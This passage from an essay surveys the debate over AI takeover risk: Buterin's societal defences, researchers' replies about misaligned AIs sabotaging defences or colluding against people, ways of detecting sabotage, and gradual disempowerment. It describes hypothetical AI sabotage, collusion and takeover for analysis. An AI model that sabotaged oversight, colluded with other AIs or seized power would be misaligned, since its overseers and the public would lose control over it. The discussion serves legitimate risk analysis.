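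He starts with disease, where better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne infections fourfold. Quick testing and isolation might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so that reduction would stop even measles outbreaks from growing. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses would make a secret release harder. These figures are rough guesses, and an AI-designed weapon might not behave like measles.

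Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most professionals. He expects defenders to win in the end because software developers will be able to run bug-finding and verification tools before they release a program. He was still making this case in 2026, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*. He expects bugs to remain where people cannot state exactly what they want or where security doesn't matter much, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive can avoid both problems. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not produce secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be less impressive than the scenario assumes.

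Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attempting such an attack, so his argument doesn't depend on people defeating the attack completely. The argument is stronger for an AI that can wait and has something to lose than for one that developers are about to discover or replace, which may prefer a poor chance of success to none.

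His defences have three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, so that Consensus-1 cannot command it. The AI must be unable to hack all the defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that people lose the will to defend themselves. To prevent this, he wants people, especially politicians and officials, to have their own AI assistants that are loyal to them and can detect manipulation.

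Buterin would make society harder to attack ("armor the sheep") and rely less on a single power to hunt down every threat, because an AI could take over that power and use it to attack. He favours slowing the development of superintelligence, but he fears that putting one trusted AI far ahead of all others would leave everyone unprotected if that AI turned out to be misaligned.

### The problem of misaligned defenders

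Several researchers replied to Buterin in a discussion that Kokotajlo (2025) began with *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. The main objection was that people would need AI to build the defences, and in the scenario all the best AIs are misaligned. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that such AIs might produce a poor version of a crucial defence, or none at all. The same problem applies to loyal assistants, because in the scenario nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal. Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences early even if they could. He noted that chatbots had already encouraged delusions in some users, and that nobody had prepared an AI that could talk those users out of their delusions.

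Tom Davidson, another researcher, suggested that the developer's staff could catch sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the AI kept missing good ideas, the staff would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubted that suspicion would lead to action. He compared the staff to members of the public who worry about OpenAI's power today. Those people cannot easily tell a company with different priorities from one with bad intentions, so they rarely agree on what to do. Lukas Finnveden answered that if the whole company insisted on the defences, it would have far more influence over its AI than a few worried employees would.

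Having several superintelligences would not necessarily help either. Finnveden expected misaligned ones to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Someone else suggested that one might get a better deal by siding with humanity, but Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce the deal once the AI no longer needed them. Barak's comparison of resources and Buterin's plan both assume that the defenders' systems stay on the defenders' side.

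They also disagreed about whether defenders could overcome a six-month lead. Kokotajlo thought they probably could not. Davidson thought they could, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. The effect of a lead depends on how quickly AI is improving. A system that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable if abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable if they double every month. Buterin conceded in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that in the worst case a sudden leap would let whoever made it find every other improvement first and take over.

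Kokotajlo agreed with much of Buterin's case, including that building one dominant AI was a mistake and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. He thought the answer to the question about sheep and wolves varied from case to case. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is impractical. For superintelligence, he thought aligning the most powerful systems was essential and aligning the weaker ones was less important.

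Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote a longer critique of Narayanan and Kapoor. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. They argue that ordinary security depends on assumptions that spies cannot make. Users know which of their tools they can trust, since a spam filter is not working against them. Attackers spend less on any one victim than a government could. And hackers never overturn the laws against hacking.

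Intelligence agencies, which face opponents like Mossad, work hard to check that their own employees are loyal. Alexander and his colleagues want alignment to have the same priority in AI. They think controlling an AI without aligning it works only while the AI is about as capable as people. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone. But agencies also limit what loyal employees can see, because their checks sometimes fail, so the analogy supports both aligning AI and restricting it.

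The critique also argues that people adopt new technology less carefully than claimed. Hospitals are slow to approve AI tools for predicting disease, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for an institution to approve it. In 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its AI, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down briefly, then put it back. The most cautious organisations may therefore have little influence on how quickly people give AI responsibility. In the later essay *My AI Opinions*, Alexander suggested that very capable AI would take about ten years to spread through the economy, half as long as personal computers took.

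The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of speculative risks to that of people who played down COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still required several unproven assumptions. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that nuclear war is so different from these risks, since two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. They argue that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a risk were zero. That seems right. Tolerating a repeated risk requires enough confidence that the yearly chance is very small, though not a precise estimate, and large disagreements among forecasters make that confidence hard to obtain.

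In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published an article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that a very strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that alignment remained unsolved. They still disagreed about how likely such a system was in the near future. Much of their dispute about whether a failure could be unrecoverable is therefore about when AI will be able to cause one.

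### Losses that no single incident reveals

A society could also lose control of its future without suffering a catastrophic incident. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms build up. Manipulation reduces trust, attacks leave infrastructure vulnerable, and economic upheaval weakens governments. Each harm looks manageable, but together they use up a society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

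Accumulating harm makes the yearly risk in the earlier calculation grow. If the yearly risk of final loss starts at 0.1 per cent and stays there, the chance of getting through a century is 90 per cent. If the risk rises by 2 per cent of its value each year, the chance of getting through falls to 73 per cent, and if it rises by 5 per cent, to about 7 per cent. Even in the last case, the yearly risk would still be below 0.2 per cent after ten years, and few people would notice the change.

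Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a different process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over most of these roles, those who run companies and states would have less reason to respond to ordinary people. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI rebelling. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might write laws to suit them.

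Incident response does not work against a gradual process like this, because no single event triggers a response. Suppose that people's influence over important decisions fell by 3 per cent a year, and that they reacted only when they lost 5 per cent or more in a single year. They would never react, and half of their influence would be gone in 23 years. By then they might lack the power to take it back, which would make the loss unrecoverable even though no one had died and every computer still worked.

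There is little evidence that people have begun to hand their decisions over to AI. In a survey that Alexander and his colleagues cite, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Such frequent use shows that people find AI helpful, but it doesn't show that they have stopped making the decisions themselves.

If it did begin, people might be slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see which company's product failed, and the company suffers for it. But researchers still dispute how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. The gradual effects of AI will probably look more like those of social media than like car crashes.

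Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless think that slow harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They worry about inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press, and they see a precedent in the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. Societies eventually improved those conditions. But workers could press for reform because factories could not run without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence.

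The remedies for the two dangers may also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against a superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who use AI for their own ends means spreading it more widely. Alexander and his colleagues think the conflict is smaller. They favour treaties between countries and rules for the largest companies, which they expect to both reduce the risk of a takeover and keep those companies from gaining too much power.
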